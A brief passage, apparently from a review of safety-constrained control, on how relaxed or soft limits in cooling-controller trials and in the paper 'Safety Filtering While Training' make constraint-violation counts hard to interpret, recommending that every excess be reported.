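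The limits in the cooling trials were tight enough that both controllers broke some of them. The engineers relaxed some limits during the work, sometimes because the limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, and sometimes because they ruled out settings that the existing controller was already using. These changes may have been sensible, but they make the violation counts hard to interpret.

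Some filters also allow small violations by design. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, the filter's limits on the machine's state are soft, so the machine can exceed them, with a penalty that grows with the excess. According to the paper, this change allowed the real-world experiments to run successfully. When every action breaks a limit, a soft filter can still choose the action with the smallest excess, while a strict one has no solution. But the machine may exceed soft limits even in a successful run, so the results should include the size of every excess.
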